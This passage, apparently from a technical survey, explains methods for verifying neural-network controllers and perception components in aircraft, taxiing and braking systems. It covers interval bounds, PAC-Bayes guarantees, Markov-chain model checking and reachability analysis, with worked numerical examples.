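The annual competition for these tools gives a rough idea of their reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks of very different sizes:

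| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the set, with 138 million parameters. The tools attempted 18 problems on it, but that does not show they can reliably verify networks of this size. Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the problems let a single pixel vary and others let all of them vary, and even a huge network may have few neurons that can switch when only one pixel varies.

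Tools often settle the problems that the organisers set. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the previous year's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and they observe that the best tools have converged on this design. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the competition now allows about two minutes for each property.

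For cameras, choosing T is as much an obstacle as the size of the network. One benchmark verifies that an indoor robot's classifier gives the same label when the camera moves by a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Rain and low sun change every pixel in ways that no small box around an image describes. Another benchmark, for a taxiing aircraft, joins a network that generates runway images to the controller that reads them. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that control the appearance of the scene. A verifier can handle four inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

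When exact methods are too slow, two of the competing tools, NNV and its successor n2v, can use conformal prediction instead. They run the network on sampled inputs and bound the outputs with a stated probability. This works for larger networks, but it no longer guarantees the bound for every input, which was the reason for using a verifier instead of a test.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. In the 2025 competition, three tools gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers, though 55 came from one whose proofs carry no guarantee by design. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Since 2025 they have listed independently checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs seem more useful to a safety assessor than further gains in speed. An AI coding assistant largely wrote the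 2026 runner-up in two months, and assessors would more easily trust such a program's answers if a small, separate checker could confirm them.

### Uncertain weights

A verifier normally treats a network's weights as fixed. If they can vary too, for example because the manufacturer will retrain the network, the analyst can give each weight an interval. The product of a weight in [−0.1, 0.2] and an input in [1, 3] takes its extreme values at the endpoints of the two intervals. The four endpoint products are −0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, so the product lies in [−0.3, 0.6]. Adding such ranges and applying the ReLU gives bounds that hold for every network whose weights lie in their intervals.

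When both weights and inputs vary, the dependency problem gets worse. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, reduces it by bounding how fast the output can change. If the output can only rise as each uncertain quantity rises, its extremes are at two opposite corners of the box, so the analyst evaluates the network there. If the output might also fall as a quantity rises, the method widens the result by the steepest possible fall multiplied by the width of that quantity's range. Meyer applies this to every group of consecutive layers that ends at a given layer and keeps the overlap of the results. In his simulations, the method was more precise and faster than an extension of a standard linear technique, although the standard technique often does better when only the inputs vary.

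Interval weights give a guarantee for all networks in the box, including ones that training would almost never produce. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, allows a weaker claim. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define *probabilistic safety* as

P_safe(T, S) = P over w [ f_w(x) is in S for every x in T ]

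where w is a set of weights drawn from the distribution that training produced. They compute a lower bound as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights and put a small box around it.
2. Propagate T and the box through the network together, using intervals or linear bounds.
3. Keep the box if every possible output is in S.
4. Repeat many times, merge overlapping boxes and add up the probability of the weights inside them.

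P_safe is stricter than a separate probability for each input because the condition "for every x" is inside the probability. If one input fails under a tenth of the possible weights and another fails under a different tenth, each is safe with probability 90%, but the probability that both are safe is only 80%.

Wicker and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that advises aircraft to climb or descend:

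| Property over the chosen inputs | Lower bound, intervals | Lower bound, linear |
|---|---|---|
| "Descend" is always the top advice | 0.974 (136 s) | 0.980 (723 s) |
| "Climb" is always the top advice | 0.970 (117 s) | 0.987 (628 s) |
| "Descend" is never the top advice | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (139 s) |
| "Climb" is never the top advice | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (148 s) |

On handwritten digits, for a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the bound came within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks. But each pixel could change by only 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 1. High dimensions make larger claims difficult. With a million independent weights, a single box centred on the average weights has to extend about 5.3 standard deviations in each direction to contain 90% of the probability, and every network in it has to be safe.

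The 0.98 in the table means that at least 98% of the networks drawn from the distribution give the required advice throughout T. It doesn't mean that the advice is right in 98% of encounters, because the calculation has no distribution over encounters. If a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in every aircraft, there is up to a 2% chance that the whole fleet has the same fault. Once that network has been drawn, its weights are known, and an ordinary verifier can check it directly.

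Like the intervals of a credal Bayesian network, P_safe depends on the engineer's prior for the weights. It also depends on the approximation used in training.

### Failure rates over whole runs

The direct approach is to draw environments at random, run the policy from start to finish in each, and count failures. The bounds used for a classifier's misses apply unchanged, so 20 failures in 1,000 independent runs put the failure rate below 2.9% with 95% confidence. Counting failures this way requires no model of the network or of how errors depend on each other, because a crash caused by several bad frames in a row is counted like any other.

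A bound computed from the failure count is no longer valid if the same runs helped to choose the policy. Suppose an engineer tests 100 policies, each with a true failure rate of 5%, in 100 environments each and picks the best. A given policy completes all its runs without failure with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the policies fail independently, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them does so. The engineer would then wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 3%. A union bound over all 100 policies raises the limit to 7.3%, which is correct, but it assumes a list of policies fixed in advance, whereas training a network amounts to choosing from infinitely many.

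Anirudha Majumdar, Alec Farid and Anoopkumar Sonar deal with this in *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the underlying theorem comes from the theory of how well learned classifiers do on new data. They put an environment in the place of a labelled example and a policy in the place of a classifier. The engineer fixes a distribution P₀ over policies before seeing any of the environments, trains on N of them, and ends up with another distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

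C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

When the robot draws its policy from P, Ĉ(P) is its average failure rate in the N training environments and C(P) is its failure rate in new ones. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if training changed nothing and increases as P moves away from P₀. If P₀ gives 100 policies equal probability and training settles on one of them, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

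Because the penalty is explicit, training can minimise the whole bound, including the penalty, instead of the failure rate alone. Majumdar and his colleagues trained policies this way for obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and also flew a small drone among obstacles.

The next table applies the theorem to the choice among 100 policies, assuming no failures and 95% confidence. The last column uses a sharper version, which replaces the square-root bound with −ln(1 − C) ≤ [KL + ln(2√N/δ)]/N when there are no failures.

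| Environments | Fresh test of one fixed policy | PAC-Bayes, formula above | PAC-Bayes, sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 23% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.28% | 0.0015% |

A fresh test gives the lowest bound in every row, so an engineer with plenty of environments should hold some back for testing. When environments are scarce, PAC-Bayes is worth using despite its higher bound, because each environment serves for both training and the guarantee. The bound is higher still for networks. If P and P₀ are normal distributions of equal spread and training moves each of 10,000 weights by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 50. After 1,000 failure-free environments, the two versions of the PAC-Bayes bound are 17% and 5.6%.

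The prior matters less here than in Wicker and colleagues' method, because a badly chosen P₀ makes the PAC-Bayes bound loose but not invalid. The bound does require new environments to come from the same distribution as the old ones, so a guarantee from simulated rooms applies only to further rooms from that simulator.

### From possible actions to a collision probability

A collision results from many decisions, but a verifier handles only one at a time. To cover a sequence of decisions, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, describe the policy with sets and the aircraft's motion with probabilities. Their networks issue one of nine advisories each second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each possible previous advisory has its own network, with four inputs: the difference in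 altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time τ until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A failure occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when τ reaches zero.

The method divides the input space into boxes, called cells. For each cell c, a verifier finds the set A(c) of all advice that the network could give somewhere in it. If A(c) has more than one member, the program splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size. Checking the corners first saves time, because different advice at two corners is enough to show that the cell needs splitting. For the full problem, this took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for equally small cells everywhere.

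The motion follows assumed probabilities. The other aircraft accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. After any manoeuvre advice, the pilot responds a second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, the bound for each cell is

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × [ max of P(c′) over the cells c′ that outcome i can lead to ]

The program sets P to 1 for collision cells and 0 elsewhere, then applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. Both maximums are pessimistic because the outer one takes the worst advice the network might give in the cell, and the inner one takes the worst cell the aircraft might reach.

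The probability of failure was at most 0.0605 in any cell, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft come close. The worst case had both aircraft descending fast, with the other one about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. These are probabilities per encounter under a deliberately harsh model of the pilots, so they can't be compared directly with aviation's limit per flight hour.

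### What the action sets lose

Replacing a network with the set of its possible actions discards the information about which action it takes in which state. Suppose a car approaching a post has five steps to get at least 1 m to either side. Its policy moves it 0.4 m right each step if it is at or right of the post's centre, and 0.4 m left otherwise. If the car starts 0.05 m right of centre, it is 1.25 m to the right after three steps.

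If a single cell covers everything within 0.5 m of the centre and has the action set {left, right}, the model allows left, right, left, right, left, and the car hits the post. This happens even if the analyst tracks the car's position exactly. The real policy never produces this sequence. With cells 0.2 m wide, only the middle cell allows both actions. One step takes the car out of that cell and into a region where each cell allows only one direction, so the car clears the post whichever way it went first. The loss therefore depends on the size of the cells that allow both actions relative to the distance the car covers in one step.

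Katz and colleagues measured how much splitting the cells helped in a smaller version of their problem, in which the other aircraft descends at 90 feet per second:

| Cells split | Number of cells | Time | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advice is ambiguous | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where the next cell makes a large difference | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the choice of advice makes a large difference | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

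Nearly all of the improvement came from locating the next state more precisely. Splitting further over ambiguous advice lowered the bound by another 12% and took four times as long. This doesn't show that action sets are harmless in general, because the first round of splitting had already made the ambiguous cells small. Without that round, the aircraft analysis could have had a problem like the car's zigzag.

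The final bounds are still somewhat pessimistic, but apparently not by much. Katz and colleagues compared them with two estimates, one from 1,000 simulations with various starting points and the other from analysing the large table of advice that the networks had been trained to imitate. In level flight, the bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both. The calculation also exposed a mistake in how the researchers had generated the policy, which they say they might otherwise have overlooked.

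The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits policies that receive a few physical quantities rather than images. It also assumes the four inputs are exact. If the altitude difference could be wrong by up to 50 feet, an analyst could collect the possible advice from every cell within 50 feet and use the combined set. The bound would still be valid, but, as with any set model, a rare 50-foot error would count as much as a common 5-foot one.

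## Computing the failure probability of the whole loop

A state-by-state confusion matrix, unlike a set, records how often each error occurs. Combining the matrix with known dynamics gives a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A program called a *model checker* can then calculate the probability that the chain reaches a failure state.

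### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The probability of moving from state s to s′ is the total probability Z(ŝ | s) of all the estimates ŝ for which the policy π and the dynamics f lead there:

P(s′ | s) = Σ Z(ŝ | s), over every ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′

Let Vₖ(s) be the probability of failure within k steps, starting from s. V₀ is 1 in the failure states and 0 elsewhere. Failure states keep the value 1, and for every other state

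Vₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × Vₖ(s′)

After T rounds, the value of the starting state is the probability of failure within T steps. Each round is one pass through the table, so long horizons take little extra work. The size of the calculation depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the network's parameters.

### A taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. Boeing is developing TaxiNet as part of an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centreline. On 11,108 test images, its average errors were 1.2 m in distance and 7.9° in heading.

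The researchers divide the 16 m width of the taxiway into five cells and the permitted headings, up to 35° either way, into three. They name two failures: leaving the taxiway and exceeding 35°. With these cells, the network gets the position right in 62% of images and the heading in 70%. The heading errors are very uneven:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
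|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network then puts it on the centreline with probability 0.842, to the left with 0.010 and to the right with 0.148. The controller turns right if the estimate is "centred, pointing left", or "left of the line" with any heading except right. The probability of a right turn is

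0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266

This unnecessary turn puts the aircraft one cell to the right, pointing right. A second right turn would take it past 35°, but that requires another bad estimate, which has probability 0.037 in the new state. The probability of exceeding the heading limit within two moves is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.98%. Sequences that start with a left turn add only about five in a million, because the network recognises a left heading much more reliably.

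The model includes an optional *run-time guard*, which checks each image before the controller uses the estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of neuron activity in TaxiNet that accompanied large errors. The guard rejects an image that produces such a pattern and the camera takes another, up to ten times, after which the system aborts. The guard rejected 18% of the test images. Among the rest, the share of right headings that TaxiNet mistook for left ones fell from 10.7% to 4.8%, which accounts for most of the improvement over two moves.

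Păsăreanu and colleagues published the model's code, and its probabilities give these results for longer runs:

| Moves | Heading limit exceeded, no guard | Taxiway left, no guard | Heading limit exceeded, guard | Taxiway left, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 0% | 0.43% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 29 | about 25% | about 21% | about 13% | about 14% |

PRISM, a widely used model checker, took less than a tenth of a second to run the timed 29-move calculation. But the results don't predict how a real aircraft would perform. A cell is about 3 m wide on average and covers more than 20° of heading, and every turn in the model moves the aircraft by a whole cell. The model also gives each action exactly one next state, although aircraft at opposite edges of a cell could end up in different cells. The model is more useful for comparing designs, for instance with and without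 the guard, than for supporting a bound.

Two of the model's independence assumptions are also questionable. It draws position and heading errors separately, though a poor image could spoil both estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues say a confusion matrix over pairs of position and heading would be more precise, but it would need 225 entries instead of 34. The model also treats every repeated image as an independent draw, though if low sun caused the first rejection, it would probably cause the second too. Under this assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million.

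### Choosing a controller from the model

The TaxiNet study analyses an existing controller. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) use similar models to design one, using a method called DeepDECS. In their running example, a robot travels between waypoints in a space it shares with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller either proceeds or waits. The probability that the robot finishes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9. Subject to that requirement, the designer wants as few collisions and as short a journey as possible.

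DeepDECS has three stages:

1. Run one or more checks on the network's answers to a representative test set, and count errors separately for each combination of passed and failed checks. One check requires a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8. Another requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. With n checks there are 2ⁿ confusion matrices.
2. Take a Markov chain that describes the robot with perfect perception and insert the measured error probabilities.
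3. Leave the controller's choices open, such as the probability of proceeding after a doubtful "clear", and search for values that meet the requirement. Keep the controllers that no other controller beats on both safety and time.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose there are 20 waypoints, the robot is on a collision course in 10% of the images it takes, and it takes a new image after each wait. The check passes for 80% of images. The network misses 2% of collision courses when the check passes and 20% when it fails, and it never gives a false alarm. The controller trusts every "clear" that passes the check, and proceeds after one that fails it with probability c:

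| c | Journeys without a collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 7.7 |
| 0.72 | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 88.3% | 2.1 |

A designer who wants the shortest permitted journey would choose c = 0.72, which leaves no margin. If the miss rate after a failed check is really 25%, only 88.5% of journeys avoid a collision. The cautious controller with c = 0 never relies on that rate.

Calinescu and colleagues treat the network's errors as purely random, on the grounds that a trained network no longer learns. Even if they are, the designer knows their rates only from a finite test set, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that DeepDECS doesn't calculate confidence intervals. Searching for the best controller makes this omission more serious because the search tends to favour controllers whose risk the data happen to understate, as happens when someone tests 100 policies and reports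 the best result. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to repeat the search after each update to the network.

### Intervals and the worst case

For an interval MDP, the model checker has to find the distribution within the permitted ranges that makes failure most likely. For one state, it can do this by hand-sized arithmetic. Suppose three next states are possible:

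| Next state | Probability | Later chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 |
| Near | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Safe | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 |

The algorithm first gives every next state its lower bound, which uses 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.71 of the probability. It then hands out the remaining 0.29, starting with the worst state. "Fail" takes 0.04 and reaches its upper bound, "near" takes 0.20 and reaches its own, and "safe" gets the last 0.05. The chance of failure is

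0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.11

Starting with the best state assigns all of the 0.29 to "safe", so the chance of failure is 0.01 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03. The true chance is therefore between 0.03 and 0.11 if the ranges and the later chances are correct.

No other distribution within the ranges gives more than 0.11, because moving probability from a worse state to a better one lowers the total.

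To cover a whole run, the model checker repeats this update for every state:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a, max over p in the ranges for s and a, of Σ p(s′) × Vₖ(s′)

This procedure is called *interval value iteration*. The inner maximum is the calculation above, and the outer maximum is over the actions a, which in these models often represent imprecision in the grid. For example, a car in a 5 m cell that moves 2 m may stay in the cell or enter the next one, depending on where it started, so the model allows both outcomes and the algorithm uses the worse one. A model with exact error probabilities can therefore still give a range of failure probabilities.

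The bound holds only if the model includes every next cell that the real system can reach. Peper and colleagues build such a model for a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and whose position a neural network estimates from camera images. Their published algorithm finds the next cells by running the controller and dynamics from the corners of each cell. This covers the whole cell only if the most extreme outcomes start from the corners, but a neural policy may choose a different action in the middle. The verifiers that Katz and colleagues used for aircraft advice could check the whole cell for such actions.

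### One unknown table or a new one at every step

A false-alarm rate given as 0.1 to 0.3 may be fixed but unknown, or it may vary within that range from step to step. These two interpretations can give different failure probabilities.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a false alarm makes a warehouse robot swerve out of its lane. A second false alarm at the next step would stop the robot in time; otherwise it hits a shelf. If the rate is a fixed number p, the chance of hitting the shelf is p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the rate can change between steps, the chance can be as high as 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, when the rate is 0.3 at the first step and 0.1 at the second.

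Interval value iteration bounds the failure probability for a changing rate, because it uses the worst distribution for each state at each step. Its bound of 0.27 also holds for a fixed rate, since a constant rate is one of the permitted sequences, but it is looser than necessary. In the five-frame braking example, fixed and changing rates both give 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, because a higher miss rate is worse in every frame. They also give the same result if there is no time limit and each unknown probability belongs to only one state. TaxiNet's model doesn't meet the second condition, because it uses the same position errors for all three headings.

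Bounding the fixed rate exactly is much harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried it with FACT, a tool that represents each unknown probability by a symbol, derives one formula for the failure probability, and searches for the formula's highest and lowest values within the confidence intervals. Each symbol has the same value wherever it appears, so the rates can't change between steps. But the formulas grow quickly, and the researchers could analyze no more than three moves within a two-hour limit.

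For a machine that works outdoors, a changing rate seems the better assumption because light and weather change during a trip. It is also easier to compute with. But it requires more from the data, because the range has to hold in every condition, not just on average. If pooled images give a false-alarm rate of 0.2 but the rate in fog is 0.6, a range of 0.1 to 0.3 is wrong in fog.

### When the error rate varies inside a cell

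Pooling causes a similar problem even in constant weather, because every cell in the grid contains many true states. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address this for a car that brakes when its detector finds an obstacle. One of their detectors is a simulated one whose probability of detecting the obstacle at a distance of x metres is

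p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

This gives detection rates of 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. Suppose an analyst uses a single cell for all distances from 30 to 40 m, and the detector finds the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 frames spread evenly over it. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.469 to 0.531, which contains the cell's average detection rate but excludes the rates at both ends. More data would narrow the interval and exclude the rates at even more distances in the cell. If a car's decisive frame comes at 40 m, its miss rate is 62%, while the model's upper bound is 53%.

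Cleaveland and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into cells.
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each cell, using the union bound to make all of them hold together at confidence level 1 − α.
3. Fit a *logistic regression*, an S-shaped curve giving the detection rate at each distance, to all the data. Take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values in a cell, and extend the interval for that cell by δ in both directions.

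Extending the interval by δ on each side is enough if the true rate varies by no more than δ within the cell. The average lies within the range of true rates, so no true rate can then be more than δ from it. In the example, δ is 0.245, and the interval grows from [0.469, 0.531] to [0.224, 0.776]. The wider interval contains all the true rates, but it is more than twice as wide as their range of 0.378 to 0.622.

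Smaller cells reduce the extension and leave fewer frames in each cell. With 100 frames for every metre and the same detector, cells centred on 35 m give the following intervals, each at 95% confidence on its own:

| Cell width | Frames | Interval from the counts | δ | Final interval | Final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.245 | 0.224 to 0.776 | 0.55 |
| 2 m | 200 | 0.429 to 0.571 | 0.050 | 0.379 to 0.621 | 0.24 |
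| 0.5 m | 50 | 0.355 to 0.645 | 0.012 | 0.343 to 0.657 | 0.31 |

The 2 m cells work best here. Half-metre cells need 20 times as many rows as 10 m cells, and the counts in the smaller cells are so low that the interval starts to widen again.

The paper's theorem combines these perception intervals with a model of the controller and dynamics that includes every possible next cell. With probability at least 1 − α over the data, the true probability of a safe run lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker finds. This guarantee assumes that δ is large enough, so 1 − α doesn't cover the risk that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. A logistic curve rises or falls smoothly, so if the detector had a blind spot at one distance, the curve would miss it and δ would be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the assumption largely held in their experiments, and leave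 its theoretical analysis to later work.

### Emergency braking in simulation

In both experiments, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must not come within 5 m of it. When the detector finds the obstacle, the controller calculates the time to collision and a second measure based on stopping distance, then applies no, light or full braking. When the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake in that step. Each test run starts with the car 50 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

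The second experiment replaces the formula with YOLO11, an object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. To measure its detection rates, the researchers drove the car towards a parked Toyota 500 times at a steady 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 labelled frames. They then ran the braking system 500 times from the usual starting point. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true crash rate lies between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence.

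They compared their method with three simpler ones over a range of cell widths, checking in each case whether the model's range contained the measured probability of a safe run:

| Perception model | Simulated detector | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Contained it at every cell width | Contained it at every cell width |
| Intervals without the extension | Contained it only for very small cells | Contained it only for small cells |
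| Observed frequencies, no intervals | Similar, with narrower ranges | Never contained it |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Almost the same result as with the true detection rates | Failed for small cells |

The last row shows the danger of testing a method on data that suit it. The simulated detector follows a logistic curve exactly, so a fitted logistic curve describes it almost perfectly. YOLO11 doesn't follow one exactly, and the fitted curve's confidence intervals account for uncertainty about its parameters but not for the possibility that its shape is wrong. The method is less sensitive to a wrong shape when it uses the curve only to estimate how much the rate varies within a cell.

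The full method's ranges were valid, but the researchers describe them as quite loose for large cells. With the simulated detector, ranges computed with 70% of the extension still contained the measured probability. The theorem gives no condition under which a smaller extension is safe, so a designer who uses one loses the guarantee.

The experiment is good evidence that ignoring variation within a cell can produce false bounds. It is weaker evidence for the stated confidence level, because the Clopper–Pearson formula treats the 181,000 frames as independent, but they come from only 500 approaches and neighbouring frames look alike. The test was possible because the crash rate was high and 500 runs could measure it to within four percentage points, but that many runs could not check a bound of 10⁻⁷.

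### What a fine grid costs

Every cell in a grid needs data, and each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of cells. Peper and colleagues divide their simulated car's position into 37 ranges and its speed into 29, which makes 1,073 cells. With 11 possible ranges for the position error, the table has 11,803 entries. A third quantity with 30 ranges would raise this to about 350,000. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) multiplies the entries again by building a separate table for each environment condition. This keeps errors in fog from being averaged with errors in other conditions, but each condition needs its own full set of images.

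The confidence level has to hold for all these entries at once. Peper and colleagues' published algorithm divides α among the 11 entries in a row, but not among the 1,073 rows. With an α of 5%, up to 54 rows on average could contain a wrong interval. Dividing α among all 11,803 entries would fix this and widen the intervals only moderately.

Estimates that never occurred in the test data are harder to deal with, because the same algorithm creates intervals only for those that did. Păsăreanu and colleagues dropped unobserved errors from most of their interval calculations to save time. Leaving them out made very little difference in the one case where they could compare, the heading limit over two moves. It may make more difference to the probability of leaving the taxiway. The test set contains 398 images from the far left cell, and the network did not place the aircraft to the right of the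 line in any of them. By the rule of three, that error could still have a probability as high as 0.75%. It is among the most dangerous errors in that cell, because it can make the controller turn left, off the taxiway. With the aircraft in that cell and pointing straight ahead, the model's probability of leaving the taxiway on the next move is 0.8%. Including the unobserved error at its upper limit would raise this to 1.3%.

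Rarely visited cells give the widest intervals. If the detector misses nothing in 100 frames from a cell, the upper end of a 95% interval for its miss rate is 3.6%. With 10 frames it is 31%, and with none it is 100%. An interval from 0 to 1 is *vacuous*, meaning it excludes nothing, and the model checker then assumes the most harmful error. If the car can reach such cells with a probability of up to 2%, they can add up to two percentage points to the bound on failure, far more than a target of 10⁻⁷ allows.

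Engineers can fill these cells by placing the vehicle in those states on purpose and taking pictures, since the table doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. This is more efficient than driving normally for longer, because a good controller keeps the vehicle out of those states. Engineers can also check whether every action the controller could take from such a cell keeps the vehicle safe. If so, the missing data add nothing to the bound, because a vacuous interval is in effect a set model for that cell.

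## Proving safety with bounded errors

To prove a set claim, an engineer assumes that every estimate is within a known distance of the truth, calculates every state the system could then reach, and checks that none of them is a failure. If the assumption holds and the check succeeds, failure is impossible.

### Every position the car could reach

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and leaves the lane if |x| exceeds 1. At each step its camera reports x + e, where e is the perception error, and the controller moves the car back by half the reported distance:

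x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e

The engineer knows only that |x| is at most 1 at the start and that |e| is always at most 0.2. After one step, |x| is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Over the next three steps the bound falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and it tends to 0.2. These ranges are the car's *reachable sets*, and all of them lie inside the lane.

The first step is enough for the proof. Any position within 1 m of the centre leads to one within 0.6 m, so a car that starts in the lane stays in it, however long it drives. The range from −1 to 1 is called an *invariant set* because the system cannot leave it once inside. A probability model rarely gives a guarantee for unlimited time, because if the chance of failure in each hour is fixed and above zero, failure becomes nearly certain over a long enough time.

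The proof also covers errors in any order, however they depend on each other. For example, a camera mounted slightly askew may report 0.2 m too much every time, which makes the car settle 0.2 m to the left of the centre. The proof covers this case even if nobody anticipated it. If we instead assumed that the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 m, the car's position would settle to a standard deviation of about 0.07 m, and a lasting offset of 0.2 m would look practically impossible.

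The final bound depends on the controller as well as the camera. If the controller moved the car by one and a half times the reported distance, the bound would tend to 0.6 m instead of 0.2 m.

### Why the calculated sets grow

For most systems, nobody can calculate the reachable sets exactly, so analysts enclose them in simpler shapes that include some states the system can't reach. Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so the excess can build up.

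Even the lane example goes wrong if the analyst applies interval arithmetic to x − 0.5(x + e) without simplifying it first. With x in [−1, 1], the correction 0.5(x + e) is in [−0.6, 0.6], and subtracting one interval from the other gives [−1.6, 1.6]. The calculation allows the car to be at the right edge while the controller corrects for a car at the left edge. This is the dependency problem again, and it gets worse at every step:

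| Step | True bound on the distance from the centre | Bound from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 2.5 m |
| 3 | 0.3 m | 3.9 m |
| 4 | 0.25 m | 5.9 m |

A line of algebra fixes the problem here, but this shortcut isn't available when the controller is a neural network. A verifier that returns only a range of possible actions discards how the action depends on the position. A *Taylor model* preserves most of this dependence by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an error interval. In the lane example, the position after one step is 0.5x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1], where x₀ is the starting position. After two steps it is 0.25x₀ + [−0.15, 0.15], which gives the correct bound of 0.4 m.

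The shape used to enclose the possible states can also make the bound too large. Suppose a system has two state variables, and each step rotates the set of possible states by 45° and shrinks it by 20%. After ten steps, a square of starting states is about a tenth of its original width. But if the set is enclosed in a new upright box at each step, the final box is 3.4 times as wide as the original square, which makes a stable system look unstable.

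Another difficulty arises when the controller switches abruptly between actions. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, analyse a one-tenth-scale racing car that always steers 15° to one side or the other, depending on the sign of its estimated deviation from a reference path. Whenever the range of possible estimates includes zero, the analysis has to follow both actions, and the number of branches can double at every step. Geng and colleagues keep it down by grouping branches whose sets lie close together and enclosing each group in a single larger set. They varied the number of branches allowed at each step:

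| Branches allowed | Total area of the reachable sets | Proven distance from the walls | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.06 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.61 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.46 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours |
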